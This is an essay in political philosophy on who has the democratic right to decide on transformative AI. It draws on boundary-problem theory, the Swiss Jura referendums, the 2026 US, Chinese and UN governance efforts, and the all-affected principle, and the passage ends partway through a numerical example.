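# The democratic boundary problem for decisions about transformative AI

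## What the boundary problem is and which AI decisions raise it

The democratic boundary problem is the question of who belongs to the demos, the set of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. A vote cannot answer this question, because someone must first decide who may vote, and the result cannot justify that choice. Sir Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional lawyer, wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people."

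Political theorists worked on the boundary problem with borders, secessions and voting rights in mind. It also applies to AI, because a small number of companies and governments are making choices about it that would affect people everywhere, most of whom have no vote in the countries where those choices are made.

Jennings was criticizing the doctrine of self-determination, President Woodrow Wilson's proposal during the First World War that each people should govern itself. Jennings thought it sounded reasonable only until somebody tried to apply it. *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement* (Whelan 1994) describes what happened when the peacemakers tried. Wilson's own secretary of state, Lansing, wanted to know whether the "self" was a race, a territory or a community. In Schleswig, between Germany and Denmark, the inhabitants voted in small units, and the new border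 followed the wishes of each place. Czechoslovakia, by contrast, became a state as a single whole, including border areas where most people were German. The principle of self-determination did not explain why Schleswig's Germans were treated as a people and Czechoslovakia's Germans as a minority.

### Why a vote on who votes does not help

In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius gives the example of a local referendum on congestion charges in Stockholm, in which only city residents could vote. Many people objected that suburban residents who regularly commuted into the centre should have had a vote too.

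Suppose the city had tried to settle that objection democratically, with a preliminary vote on whether to include the suburbs. That vote needs an electorate too. If only city residents take part, the suburbs have no say in whether they are included. If suburban residents take part as well, the organizers have already granted them the standing that was in dispute. An earlier vote on who takes part in the preliminary one would raise the same problem. However many votes the organizers add, the first will have an electorate that no vote has approved, so somebody has to fix a list of voters by other means, such as statute, custom, conquest or argument.

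The American political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that almost all the great philosophers of democracy had neglected the question of who legitimately makes up the people. The political theorist Frederick Whelan (not the lawyer mentioned above) gave the boundary problem its name in 1983. He argued that democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so it presupposes the group and cannot create it. He hoped that admitting this would moderate claims that democracy is the only source of legitimate government.

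If democracy is only a method, one way to end the regress is to let every society define its own people however it likes. The economist Joseph Schumpeter held this view, and *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song 2012) sets out Dahl's answer to it. On Schumpeter's account, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, and excluding black citizens did not make the American South any less democratic. Dahl called such results absurd. If he was right, and it is hard to disagree, then some lists of voters are worse than others by democratic standards, and people can give reasons for preferring one list even though they cannot choose it by a vote.

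Arrhenius also makes room for reasons, by distinguishing two ways to value democracy. A person may value it as a practical method, justified by some further ideal. A utilitarian, for example, would distribute votes in whatever way produced the greatest total well-being, so she does not need the democratic method itself to determine who votes. Or a person may value democracy as an ideal in its own right, for instance as a fair distribution of influence. Whelan's objection that democracy cannot settle its own membership applies only to this second view, and Arrhenius replies that the ideal can contain its own rule of membership. Song agrees that democracy includes values as well as procedures, above all political equality. Both can therefore stop the regress, but they disagree about who should be included. Arrhenius thinks democratic values point towards including everyone whom a decision relevantly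 affects, while Song thinks they point towards the citizens of a territorial state.

Some philosophers have given up on solving the boundary problem, and Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, describes two positions they then take. The conservative one keeps existing states, on the ground that any new line would be as arbitrary as the old. The radical one treats every electorate as permanently open to challenge by the people it leaves out. Miller is satisfied with neither, because redrawn borders have sometimes made democracy work better, and a demos whose membership is always in dispute may struggle to make coherent decisions over time.

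*Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* (2017) argues that the boundary problem distracts people who are thinking about global reform, since ordinary morality already condemns the worst exclusions, such as a racist franchise, without any theory of the demos. That is fair for the worst exclusions, but it helps less when two electorates both have a decent claim to decide.

### One region, two electorates

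The Jura, a largely French-speaking part of north-western Switzerland, is such a case. Until the 1970s it belonged to the canton of Bern, one of the member states of the Swiss federation. On 23 June 1974 its seven districts voted on whether to form their own canton. According to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, Yes won across the region as a whole, but No led in four of the districts. The outcome therefore depended on whether the Jura should decide as one people or each district was entitled to settle its own future. Separatists could point to the region's separate history, while their opponents in the south could reply that nobody should take a district out of its canton against the wishes of most of its voters.

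Bern then organized further votes "in cascade", with smaller units voting after larger ones. According to the chronology in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Canton du Jura*, three southern districts stayed with Bern, while some communes on the edge of one of them joined the Jura. The whole Swiss electorate also voted, and more than 80 per cent approved the new canton, which came into being on 1 January 1979.

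In a later ballot on a merger, held in 2013, 77 per cent of voters in the new canton were in favour and about 72 per cent in the Bernese districts were against, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Jura to remain divided*. LSE's *The last piece of the puzzle* (2021) reports that all three Bernese districts chose to remain, but the town of Moutier, inside one of them, had a majority for leaving, which two later votes in the town confirmed. The 2013 result for Moutier therefore depended on whether officials counted the votes by district or by town.

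This could happen even if no voter in Moutier was confused or dishonest. Arrhenius makes the same point about Northern Ireland, where a unionist and an Irish nationalist may both be committed democrats and still reject each other's choice of electorate. The Swiss dispute eased because land can be divided, so a town can change cantons while its neighbours stay where they are. No town can vote itself out of the effects of an AI system that reaches the whole world, so the consequences of choosing one electorate over another are harder to soften afterwards.

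### What has to be fixed before a vote

Somebody has to settle several things in advance, including who belongs to the demos, which matters it may decide, and what procedure it uses. Miller's example of a limited range of matters is Oxford City Council, which decides about rubbish collection in the city but not about health services, and few people think it undemocratic for that reason. The procedure includes whether a simple majority is enough, whether people vote directly or through representatives, and whether officials count one total or several. These questions are separate, so two people could agree that everyone in the world should have a say over a particular AI system and still disagree about whether a simple majority may approve it.

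Miller adds the area and population to which decisions apply, which he calls the domain. In his ideal case, a group of people decides on matters that are properly theirs, for an area that they and only they inhabit. Where the group, the matters and the area do not match, one can include more people, shrink the area or take matters off the agenda. Shrinking the area is hardly possible with a technology whose effects cross every border. The remaining options are to include more people, as defenders of a worldwide vote prefer, or to take the matter off the agenda, which is roughly the position of those who think no vote could authorize the danger.

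The boundary problem concerns legitimacy, the right to make a decision for others, which is easily confused with whether the decision is wise or just. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, imagines the US government planning an atmospheric nuclear test that will cause several deaths and injuries. It could test over Nevada, where the fallout would hurt only Americans, or beside the southern border, where the wind would carry it all into Mexico. Americans hold a referendum and choose the border. Whether anyone needed the test is a question about wisdom, and whether it is fair to place all the harm on Mexicans is a question about justice. The question about legitimacy is whether American voters had the right to choose for Mexicans at all, and it would remain even if they had generously chosen Nevada. An electorate can also have every right to decide and still decide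 badly.

Authorization is permission to act on behalf of others, given by people with the right to decide. A company's board can authorize managers to build an AI system on behalf of its shareholders. It cannot do so on behalf of the neighbours or people on another continent, because they never gave the board permission to pass on. Most disputes about who may decide on AI are about whether someone has the right kind of authorization from the right people.

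### Five decisions about transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that would change human life about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition is based on effects, so a system could meet it without resembling a human mind. Developing such a system would involve several decisions that people outside the deciding group have reason to care about.

One such decision is whether to train a system that may have critical capability, meaning the ability to do catastrophic harm. Suppose a company's directors approve a training run several times larger than any before it, and their own researchers think the resulting system might help a novice make a biological weapon or might escape its developers' control. The approval is a dated, signed decision that a vote could replace. But nobody knows at that point exactly what the system will be able to do, because its abilities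 emerge in training. The voters would be judging a risk imposition, which is the exposure of people to a chance of harm they did not choose.

Once a system exists, someone has to decide whether to use it or release it. In 2023 Meta gave academic researchers and some others case-by-case access to the weights of its language model LLaMA (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it). According to *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), the weights leaked about a week later and anyone could download them. LLaMA was nowhere near transformative, but the episode illustrates this kind of decision. Meta decided at an identifiable time who could have access, and an unauthorized person soon decided to give it to everyone.

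Usually nobody decides the pace of AI development. It results from thousands of choices about hiring, chip purchases, publication and launch dates, many of them made by people watching their competitors. For example, Google researchers published a technique for imitating styles in generated images but withheld the code, citing possible harm to society. Seger and colleagues report that within eleven days one person had reproduced the technique on Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, and then published the result. A vote on the pace would need a specific proposal, such as a ceiling on the computing power used in any training run before a given date, and whoever drafted it would have considerable power over the outcome.

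Developers also choose a system's aims and whom it obeys. For example, an assistant may receive conflicting instructions from the company that built it, the business that pays for it and the person using it, so it needs a rule for whose instructions take priority. A written rule of that kind can be published on a particular date, and an electorate could approve or reject it. But much of the system's behaviour depends on the choice of training data and on many small judgements about which answers to reward, which could not all be listed on a ballot.

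The remaining decision is whether to impose the result on others or hand power to it. A state whose AI systems had overwhelmed its rivals' defences might order the rest of the world to accept its terms, and that decision would be made at an identifiable time. Power can also be handed over gradually, without anyone ever deciding to do so. Automated systems already play a part in hiring, lending and predictions of reoffending, and an office that follows their recommendations a little more each year may end up with staff who no longer know how to overrule them. Either route could lead to lock-in, in which later generations can no longer change the values or institutions they inherit.

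Votes suit some AI decisions better than others. Approving a training run, releasing a model and issuing an ultimatum each happen at an identifiable time. The pace of development, the gradual transfer of power and much of what shapes a system's aims do not, so even a perfectly drawn electorate would have little to vote on until someone framed them as yes-or-no questions.

### What "democratizing AI" usually means

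People in the AI industry often talk about democracy, but mostly in another sense. Seger and colleagues found that AI companies use "democratization" to mean wider use of AI tools, wider participation in building them, broader sharing of the profits, or shared influence over how AI is governed. Stability AI, for example, adopted the motto "AI by the people, for the people" and let anyone download and modify its image model, subject to terms of use. This widened access, but the company made the decision, and the people who would live with the consequences had no vote.

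These aims can conflict. Shared control over AI could reduce access to it, because the public might well choose to restrict it, as publics restrict some medicines. Seger and colleagues mention drug-discovery tools, which directly benefit a fairly small group of researchers and which others could use to design toxins. Of the four meanings, only shared control over decisions raises the boundary problem, because a person can receive a product or a dividend without belonging to any demos.

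Seger and colleagues want decisions about AI to reflect the will of "the people being impacted". This wording can hide the fact that it already chooses an electorate, and that the choice is contested. They also describe legitimacy as a state of acceptance that the process was fair and well considered. Polls could measure acceptance, but people can accept a process run by someone with no right to run it, or resent one that was entirely proper. Acceptance and the right to decide therefore need separate treatment.

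### The rival answers

The most familiar answer is that elected national governments may decide on behalf of the citizens who chose them. The all-affected principle would instead give a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle to everyone it binds or coerces. Another view extends membership to people not yet born, and perhaps to AI systems, through proxies who hold votes or powers on their behalf. Others reject all of these answers and hold that no vote, however wide the electorate, can justify exposing everyone to a risk of catastrophe. Throughout the debate, theorists also disagree about what a person can demand when a decision affects her. Some say she can demand a vote, while Miller thinks that in general she can demand only that the people deciding give her interests due consideration.

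## The view that elected national governments may decide

The most familiar view is that an elected government may decide about AI for the same reason it may decide about taxes or defence. Its citizens chose it and can remove it at the next election if they dislike what it did. People who hold this view can accept that AI will affect foreigners, as many national decisions do, but they deny that foreigners therefore need a vote.

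In practice, companies make most decisions about transformative AI, and elected governments have so far mainly asked the companies to be careful.

### Who decides in late 2026

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues observed in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a handful of corporations in the US, China and Europe develop the most advanced AI, although its consequences will be global. In 2026, company managers still decide when to start training a model, when to release it and whose instructions it will follow. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said at an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026 that power was moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons". According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he thought the UN was poorly equipped for this shift.

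The US government has relied on voluntary promises. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most advanced models before release. On 29 September he and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI). The accord is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and chemical threats. An internal team would check the monitoring, an outside auditor would check the team's work, and each company's independent board members would review the audits and make sure that managers fixed any problems. The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)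 notes that nobody can formally enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

On 3 December officials met the signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. These commitments do not give any public official the power to stop a training run, and the last check in the scheme is a committee of the company's own directors.

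Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. It has 120 days to report to the president. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says that the force's charter reportedly raises the question of whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. American voters elect both the president and Congress, so people who want the national electorate to decide can still disagree about which of the two should act.

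The US and China have held talks on AI and reached one unwritten understanding. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that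 AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

The European Union relies on binding law. Its AI Act, still a proposal when Tallberg and colleagues wrote, is now in force and also applies to foreign companies that put general-purpose models (models that can do many tasks) on the European market.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) says the report is meant to give governments shared evidence. New co-chairs are preparing a second Dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The UN's technology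 envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from close to 50 the year before and three in 2017.

The organizers of the Barbados summit did not intend it for negotiating formal rules. Guterres used it to ask for a framework with independent oversight by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Trump, speaking in Shenzhen the same month, said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

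Companies therefore decide whether to train and release AI systems, and they choose the systems' aims within whatever law applies. The pace of development depends on competition among the companies, on their executives, who disagree about whether to slow down, and on American controls on sales of advanced chips. The Shenzhen understanding on handing power to AI covers only military decisions, and either president could abandon it without breaking a written promise.

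### Companies and the missing permission

The company managers who make these decisions know more about the systems than almost anybody else. Erman and Furendal, two political scientists in Stockholm, argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that this knowledge does not entitle them to decide for other people. They define a democratic agent as one that makes policies and laws on behalf of others, with their authorization. The authorization can be direct, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament. It can also be indirect, when a directly authorized body delegates some of its authority, as when the governments of the member states appoint the European Commission. Tech companies have neither kind, and they represent only themselves when governments invite them to help write the rules.

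Erman and Furendal argue that a company that listens to the public and passes on what it hears is still not a democratic agent, because its authority does not come from the people whose concerns it passes on.

Their argument allows private bodies to acquire authority. The Geneva Conventions, for example, give the International Committee of the Red Cross, which is not a government, a mandate to monitor how states apply humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal think that groups with moral authority, and possibly some with expert authority, might one day receive a similar role in AI. They think this is much less likely for companies whose influence comes from the market. Those companies could at most support values such as transparency in their own conduct, which would be useful but would not give them a right to decide.

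The argument is about making policy and law, so it does not automatically apply to building AI. A carmaker does not need a mandate from voters to design an engine, but it works under safety rules made by people who have one. If a company decides on its own that a chance of catastrophe is acceptable, or whose orders a system will follow when half the economy depends on it, it is deciding something the public would normally decide through law. Erman and Furendal's conclusion seems to me to apply to decisions of that size, though applying it to the release of an ordinary chatbot would be excessive.

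The White House accord does not supply the missing authorization either. Trump was elected, so he could in principle delegate some authority, but the accord contains companies' promises about how they will check systems they were already building before they signed. Even a real delegation could pass on only the permission American voters had given, which would not cover people in Brazil or Indonesia.

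In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, ask whether companies should be building artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. They define AGI as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. They complain that the public debate is only about guardrails, the rules that limit harm while development goes on. They argue that a democracy should first decide whether it wants AGI, and that development should wait for a "greenlight". They point to human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology when they choose to.

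If the public is asked only about guardrails, a company may build transformative AI unless someone gives a reason to stop it, whereas if the public must first approve the project, the company has to wait until voters agree, even if they have raised no objection. The accord takes the first approach, since it covers how the signatories will monitor their models and leaves open whether they should build them.

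Lazar and Pascal also argue that consultation is not enough. Some AI companies have asked members of the public how models should behave, but the companies still choose the topics and decide what to do with the answers. When investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, their interests will tend to prevail. So Lazar and Pascal want stronger public oversight and a publicly funded alternative to the private laboratories.

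Their deeper worry is that AGI could lead to a gradual handover of power even if it works as intended. A system better than most people at nearly every mental task would probably also govern better, and people who let it run their agencies might later let it choose their priorities too. That is a strong reason to ask for the public's consent beforehand, since people might be unable to take these tasks back once they had handed them over.

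Lazar and Pascal do not say which public has to consent, so their argument leaves the boundary problem unsolved. They refer to "the affected public", "democratic publics" and "We, the People", which are different groups. If the affected public must agree, American voters cannot consent on their own. If every democratic public must agree, one small democracy could block all the others. If any one democratic public is enough, the rest would be bound by a choice they had no part in, and Lazar and Pascal object to this when companies make the choice.

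### Why national electorates have a strong claim

The best candidate at present is the national electorate, partly because it already exists, with lists of voters, courts that can settle disputes about those lists, and a legislature whose decisions the police and the courts will enforce. Whatever its prospects, a worldwide electorate cannot pass laws today. The companies also have offices, staff and data centres within national territories. dpa-AFX reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, who hosted the summit with Guterres, argued there that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could control the concentration of power.

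National voters can also punish a bad decision. If an American president approves a reckless system, Americans can vote for his opponent, and he knows this when he decides. They have no such power over a UN panel. Song bases her case for the territorial state partly on this clear link between representatives and the people they answer to. She adds that states secure the rights without which voting means little, and that they are the main place where people develop the solidarity democracy needs.

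Miller explains more fully why equality and solidarity often favour existing states. He thinks members of a demos should have, as far as possible, an equal opportunity to influence its decisions, that is, to move the result in the direction they favour. On a single question this is nearly impossible, because the majority gets its way. Over many questions it becomes feasible if the same people vote on all of them and the same side does not always win.

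Suppose three people vote on a long series of questions, and each is equally likely to favour either side, independently of the others. One of them loses only when both of the others oppose her, which happens a quarter of the time, so she is on the winning side in three votes out of four. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 54 per cent. It approaches one half as the electorate grows but never falls below it. Real voters do not choose at random, and a permanent minority can lose every time. But in a country where alliances shift from one issue to the next, people can reasonably expect to win about as often as they lose.

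This is why Miller distrusts proposals to create a new electorate for each decision, made up of those whose interests are at stake. If people met only once, to approve or reject a training run, the losing side would have no later votes in which to make up for its loss. They also could not bargain across issues, as a national public can when it accepts job losses from automation but insists that the same government tax the companies and retrain the workers.

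Equality also depends on voters' lives being connected. Miller borrows the political philosopher Thomas Christiano's idea of a common world, in which nearly all of each person's basic interests are bound up with nearly all of everyone else's. People who share schools, roads, courts and a currency come close to this, so a permanent majority that ignores everyone else is less likely to form.

Solidarity leads people to obey decisions they voted against, because they expect their opponents to do the same next time. Without that expectation, a government would have to rely on force. Solidarity also discourages voters from supporting policies that a large group of their fellow citizens would find intolerable. Both effects would matter in a national decision on AI. Some citizens might lose their jobs if a law paused development, and all of them might be exposed to danger if a law allowed it. The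 losing side would have to accept the result either way.

Miller admits that theorists disagree about where solidarity comes from. Some think any group can develop it by cooperating for long enough, while others think people need a shared identity first. On the first view, a larger political unit might eventually develop it. Neither view suggests that this will happen within the few years in which many AI developers expect to make their most important decisions.

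Another argument for this view is that governments have a duty to the people who elected them. Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using against computer systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. Chinese citizens had no say in this, although it may affect how soon they get better AI. A defender of national electorates would say that this is normal, because governments regularly change tariffs, interest rates and immigration rules even though some of the harm falls on foreigners.

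### The mandate argument

Whether national approval is enough depends on what an election permits a government to do. The argument that it is not enough has four steps.

1. A mandate entitles a government to decide only on behalf of the people who gave it.
2. The transition to transformative AI would alter the basic situation of everyone alive.
3. Every national electorate is only a fraction of humanity.
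4. So no national government has a mandate to decide on that transition on behalf of everyone.

The third step is indisputable. No country has as much as a fifth of the world's people, and the United States has about one in twenty-five. The voters who choose its president are a smaller share still, since children and non-citizens cannot vote and many eligible voters stay at home. Adding countries together helps only partly. Lazar and Pascal noted at the start of 2024 that more than 40 countries, with over 40 per cent of the world's population, would hold elections that year. That was a record, but it still left out more than half of humanity. Each election also gave a mandate only to that country's own government, so Indian voters, for example, did not authorize the British government to act for them.

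If transformative AI is ever built, the second step follows from its definition. The step does not apply to the AI products that most companies sell today, so the argument does not affect ordinary regulation of those products.

Most of the disagreement is about the first step, because "on behalf of" can mean two things. The more plausible reading is that an electorate cannot consent for outsiders. Swedish voters can accept a danger to Sweden on their own behalf, and they can do things that happen to make life harder for Norwegians. But if they vote to expose Norwegians to a serious danger, they cannot say that the Norwegians agreed to it. The other reading, that a government may do nothing that affects people who did not elect it, is absurd, because no government could then set an interest rate, which affects people abroad.

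On this reading, the argument limits national approval much more than national refusal. If a government forbids a company on its own territory to train a possibly critical system, it exposes foreigners to no new danger, though they may miss out on some benefits. It is using the ordinary authority states have over businesses within their borders. If it approves the same training run, it accepts a risk for billions of people who never gave it permission to do so. American voters might therefore have enough authority to stop an American laboratory but not enough to let it go ahead.

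A defender of national electorates could accept this and reply that leaving the decision to companies, as happens today, is worse. Directors who approve a training run represent their company's shareholders, whereas a national legislature represents millions of citizens who would share the danger, and it will hear from opponents before it votes. I think this is right, and it is a good reason for governments to take such decisions away from companies. A national vote would be an improvement, but it would not show that the foreigners who would also face the danger have consented to it.

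### Irreversibility and the lack of an exit

The comparison with interest rates is the best reply to the mandate argument. The effects of interest rate decisions on people in other countries are tolerable because those people keep some means of protecting themselves and the decisions can be undone. When the US central bank raises rates, borrowers in other countries may suffer, but their own central banks can respond, and their governments can negotiate or borrow elsewhere. The US central bank may also reverse its decision within months. Tariffs are similar, since exporters can look for other customers and the affected country can retaliate.

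A transformative system might leave them without either. The five decisions differ a good deal in this respect.

| Decision | Can anyone undo it later? | Can other countries avoid the effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Train a possibly critical system | Usually, if the system stays contained and nobody copies it | Usually, on the same condition |
| Use or release it | The developer can withdraw an online service, but nobody can recall published weights | They can ban a service, though copies cross borders easily |
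| Set the pace | Only for the future, since nobody can recover lost time to prepare | Hardly, except by slowing the developers through an agreement |
| Choose its aims and whom it obeys | Yes, while people can still retrain it or switch it off | Often, by refusing the product |
| Impose the result or hand power to it | Perhaps never | No |

National authority looks strongest over a system's aims, because other countries can protect themselves by setting conditions for access to their markets. The EU can do this through its AI Act. In a message to the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested making market access conditional on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government had signed. National authority looks weakest over imposing the outcome on other countries, because the purpose is to leave them no choice. Authority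 over a training run falls somewhere in between, depending on a probability that experts dispute.

Irreversibility also weakens the benefits that Song and Miller expect from a national vote. Accountability works because voters can remove a government after they see what it has done. With AI, the UN panel said in a press release summarized by Xinhua, policymakers need scientific evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. If a system has already escaped its developers' control, voting out the government that approved it will not restore that control.

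Miller's case for equality has the same problem. It relies on a long series of votes, in which people who lose one can expect to win another. A vote to accept a permanent change comes once, and 49 per cent of the voters could lose it for good. Changing the electorate would not solve this, because a vote of the whole world would also leave a minority with no second chance. The problem is a reason to require more than a bare majority for an irreversible step, whoever votes.

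Other technologies share these features. A country that emits greenhouse gases changes the climate for everybody, and much of the harm will last for centuries. Nobody can retrieve the fallout from an atmospheric nuclear test, and the people downwind cannot easily escape it. Governments have emitted greenhouse gases and tested nuclear weapons without asking foreigners for permission. A defender of national electorates could cite this as proof that international practice already accepts such decisions, but many people think those governments had no right to act this way. Arrhenius's case of an American test that sends its fallout into Mexico is troubling for the same reason, so the precedents do not help a government that wants to do something similar with AI.

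The analogy does show that AI decisions differ from interest-rate decisions in degree. Interest rates also have some lasting effects, since a recession that ruins a family can permanently affect its children. AI decisions are distinctive where the harm could be enormous, would reach every country, and could not be reversed. Even then, a government might claim self-defence. If a hostile state were about to deploy a dangerous system, its neighbours could hardly be expected to wait for a worldwide vote before protecting themselves. Miller, who criticizes states for applying their laws to people abroad, similarly allows it when it is essential to self-defence, as in stopping an imminent terrorist attack. The exception is narrow, though. Both governments in a race can claim self-defence, but that does not give them permission from the countries outside the race.

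### Elected governments acting together

People who favour national electorates need not think that each country should decide alone. Miller holds that a decision can belong at a higher level when two political units are so intertwined that neither can act without serious repercussions for the other. Transformative AI would connect every country in this way, even if decisions about taxes and schools remained national. Miller also thinks that international rules negotiated by states can be legitimate without direct democratic control. On his account, the right response might be for elected governments to bargain over AI, with each answerable to its own voters. He is sceptical about democratizing the UN because he doubts that it would then make good decisions.

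This version of the view is more persuasive, and it partly answers the mandate argument. If the US and Japan agree on rules for dangerous training runs, each government has its own people's permission, and the agreement covers both populations. With enough signatories, the rules might cover most of humanity without a global election.

Many governments have no such permission from their citizens. Xi has never faced a competitive national election, so the understanding in Shenzhen was between one leader whom voters had chosen and one whom they had not. Excluding China from an agreement would leave out one of the two countries that matter most. Including it would give Chinese citizens some protection, but only if their government happens to want what they want. By Erman and Furendal's test, an unelected government cannot pass on authorization that it never received. A treaty that every state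 signed would still lack the consent of people living under such governments.

Representation also weakens as it passes through more intermediaries. According to a note to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council, earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Such arrangements give small states more weight than they would have alone. But a voter in one of those countries can influence the bloc's position only by helping to elect a government, whose diplomats then negotiate that position with the other members. If she dislikes the result, she will find it hard to know whom to blame.

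These weaknesses matter less if the agreement only restrains dangerous development. A dictatorship's promise to stop its laboratories from endangering the world is worth having even without its citizens' consent. The lack of authorization matters much more if governments agree to go ahead, especially if a few powerful ones do so and the rest must accept the consequences. The prime minister of Barbados has as good a mandate from her voters as the American president has from his, but she cannot refuse a training run in California on her citizens' behalf.

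## The view that everyone affected should have a say

The all-affected principle would give people in Barbados a say in an AI training run in California, because the run could change their lives whichever government they live under.

In *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), the political theorists Fung and Gray illustrate the idea with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas builds a giant gun that fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places get milder weather or escape rising seas, while others get worse storms. Foreign governments send spies, and one sends soldiers, because American democracy gives them no peaceful way to protect their people. Fung and Gray then imagine that the United States has a competent government and that its voters back the project because they expect to gain from it. The project would have a national mandate, but the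 people facing worse storms would still have no say in it.

### Why being affected might matter

The idea appears in the emperor Justinian's law code, as the maxim that what touches everyone must have everyone's approval. Many people trace the modern version to Dahl, who thought in 1970 that it was very probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He then listed its awkward results. For example, a Latin American friend had suggested, half-seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected his country so much.

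Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, gives two reasons for the principle. First, decision-makers may ignore the interests of people who cannot influence the decision. Second, having influence over decisions that affect you is part of autonomy, or running your own life. If a laboratory looked after Indonesians perfectly, the first reason would not apply, but Indonesians would still have no control over a large change in their lives.

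Someone who favours national electorates can reply that citizens who control their state can already use its laws to protect themselves from employers, companies and everyone else. Fung answers that states can no longer do this well enough, because so many harmful decisions come from global companies and other countries. He admits that this is an empirical claim and that his argument depends on it. For AI, the claim seems right for most countries. Americans could elect a Congress that would regulate a laboratory in California, but Kenyans could not.

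Fung applies the principle that everyone affected should have a say to companies, charities and foreign governments as well as to a person's own state. Someone might be entitled to influence over her employer, a foreign central bank and an AI laboratory, and lose that entitlement for any organization that no longer affects her regularly or deeply. He counts delegated and indirect influence as well as direct participation, so the principle does not always require a vote. It is also disputed whether being affected can ever justify a claim to a vote.

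### Who counts as affected

Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains that it is circular to read "everyone affected" in the obvious way, as the people whose lives a decision actually changes. Often, nobody can know who those people are until the decision is made, and the decision may depend on who took part.

Suppose a government has to put a noisy data centre near one of two towns, and neither wants it. If only the northern town votes, it will choose the southern site, so the southerners will be affected and should have voted. If only the southern town votes, the reverse happens. The sensible answer is to let both towns vote, because the choice puts both at risk, even though the data centre will disturb only one of them.

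In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* that, ideally, nearly everyone alive would have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever it is made. As Lagerspetz reconstructs the argument, people have an interest in the options a group rejects as well as in the one it chooses, so everyone whom any available option would affect should take part. People also have an interest in who sets the agenda, because the available options depend on it. Any dollar or hour spent on one thing could have gone to something else, so almost anyone could gain or lose from almost any decision. Goodin accepted that a nearly worldwide electorate might be impractical, and said that we should then look for the feasible arrangement that comes closest.

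An intermediate version of the principle counts probable effects, rather than only actual effects or all possible ones. Lagerspetz thinks that supporters of the principle basically want to give equal votes to all competent adults whose interests a decision is likely to affect significantly.

Suppose the world has 8 billion people and a company wants to train a new system. If it does, 10 million people who own or work for the company and its suppliers will gain 300,000 dollars each over their lifetimes. Another 100 million will lose 30,000 dollars each because the system takes some of their work. A billion customers will gain 4,000 dollars each, and the remaining 6.89 billion people will neither gain nor lose money. These figures are averages that already allow for the chance of failure. The system also has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone.

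If only actual effects count, who should have had a vote depends on what happens later. If the company trains the system safely, the 1.11 billion people who gained or lost money should have had a vote. If the catastrophe happens, all 8 billion people should have had one. If voters reject the plan, nobody's situation changes, so nobody should have had a vote.

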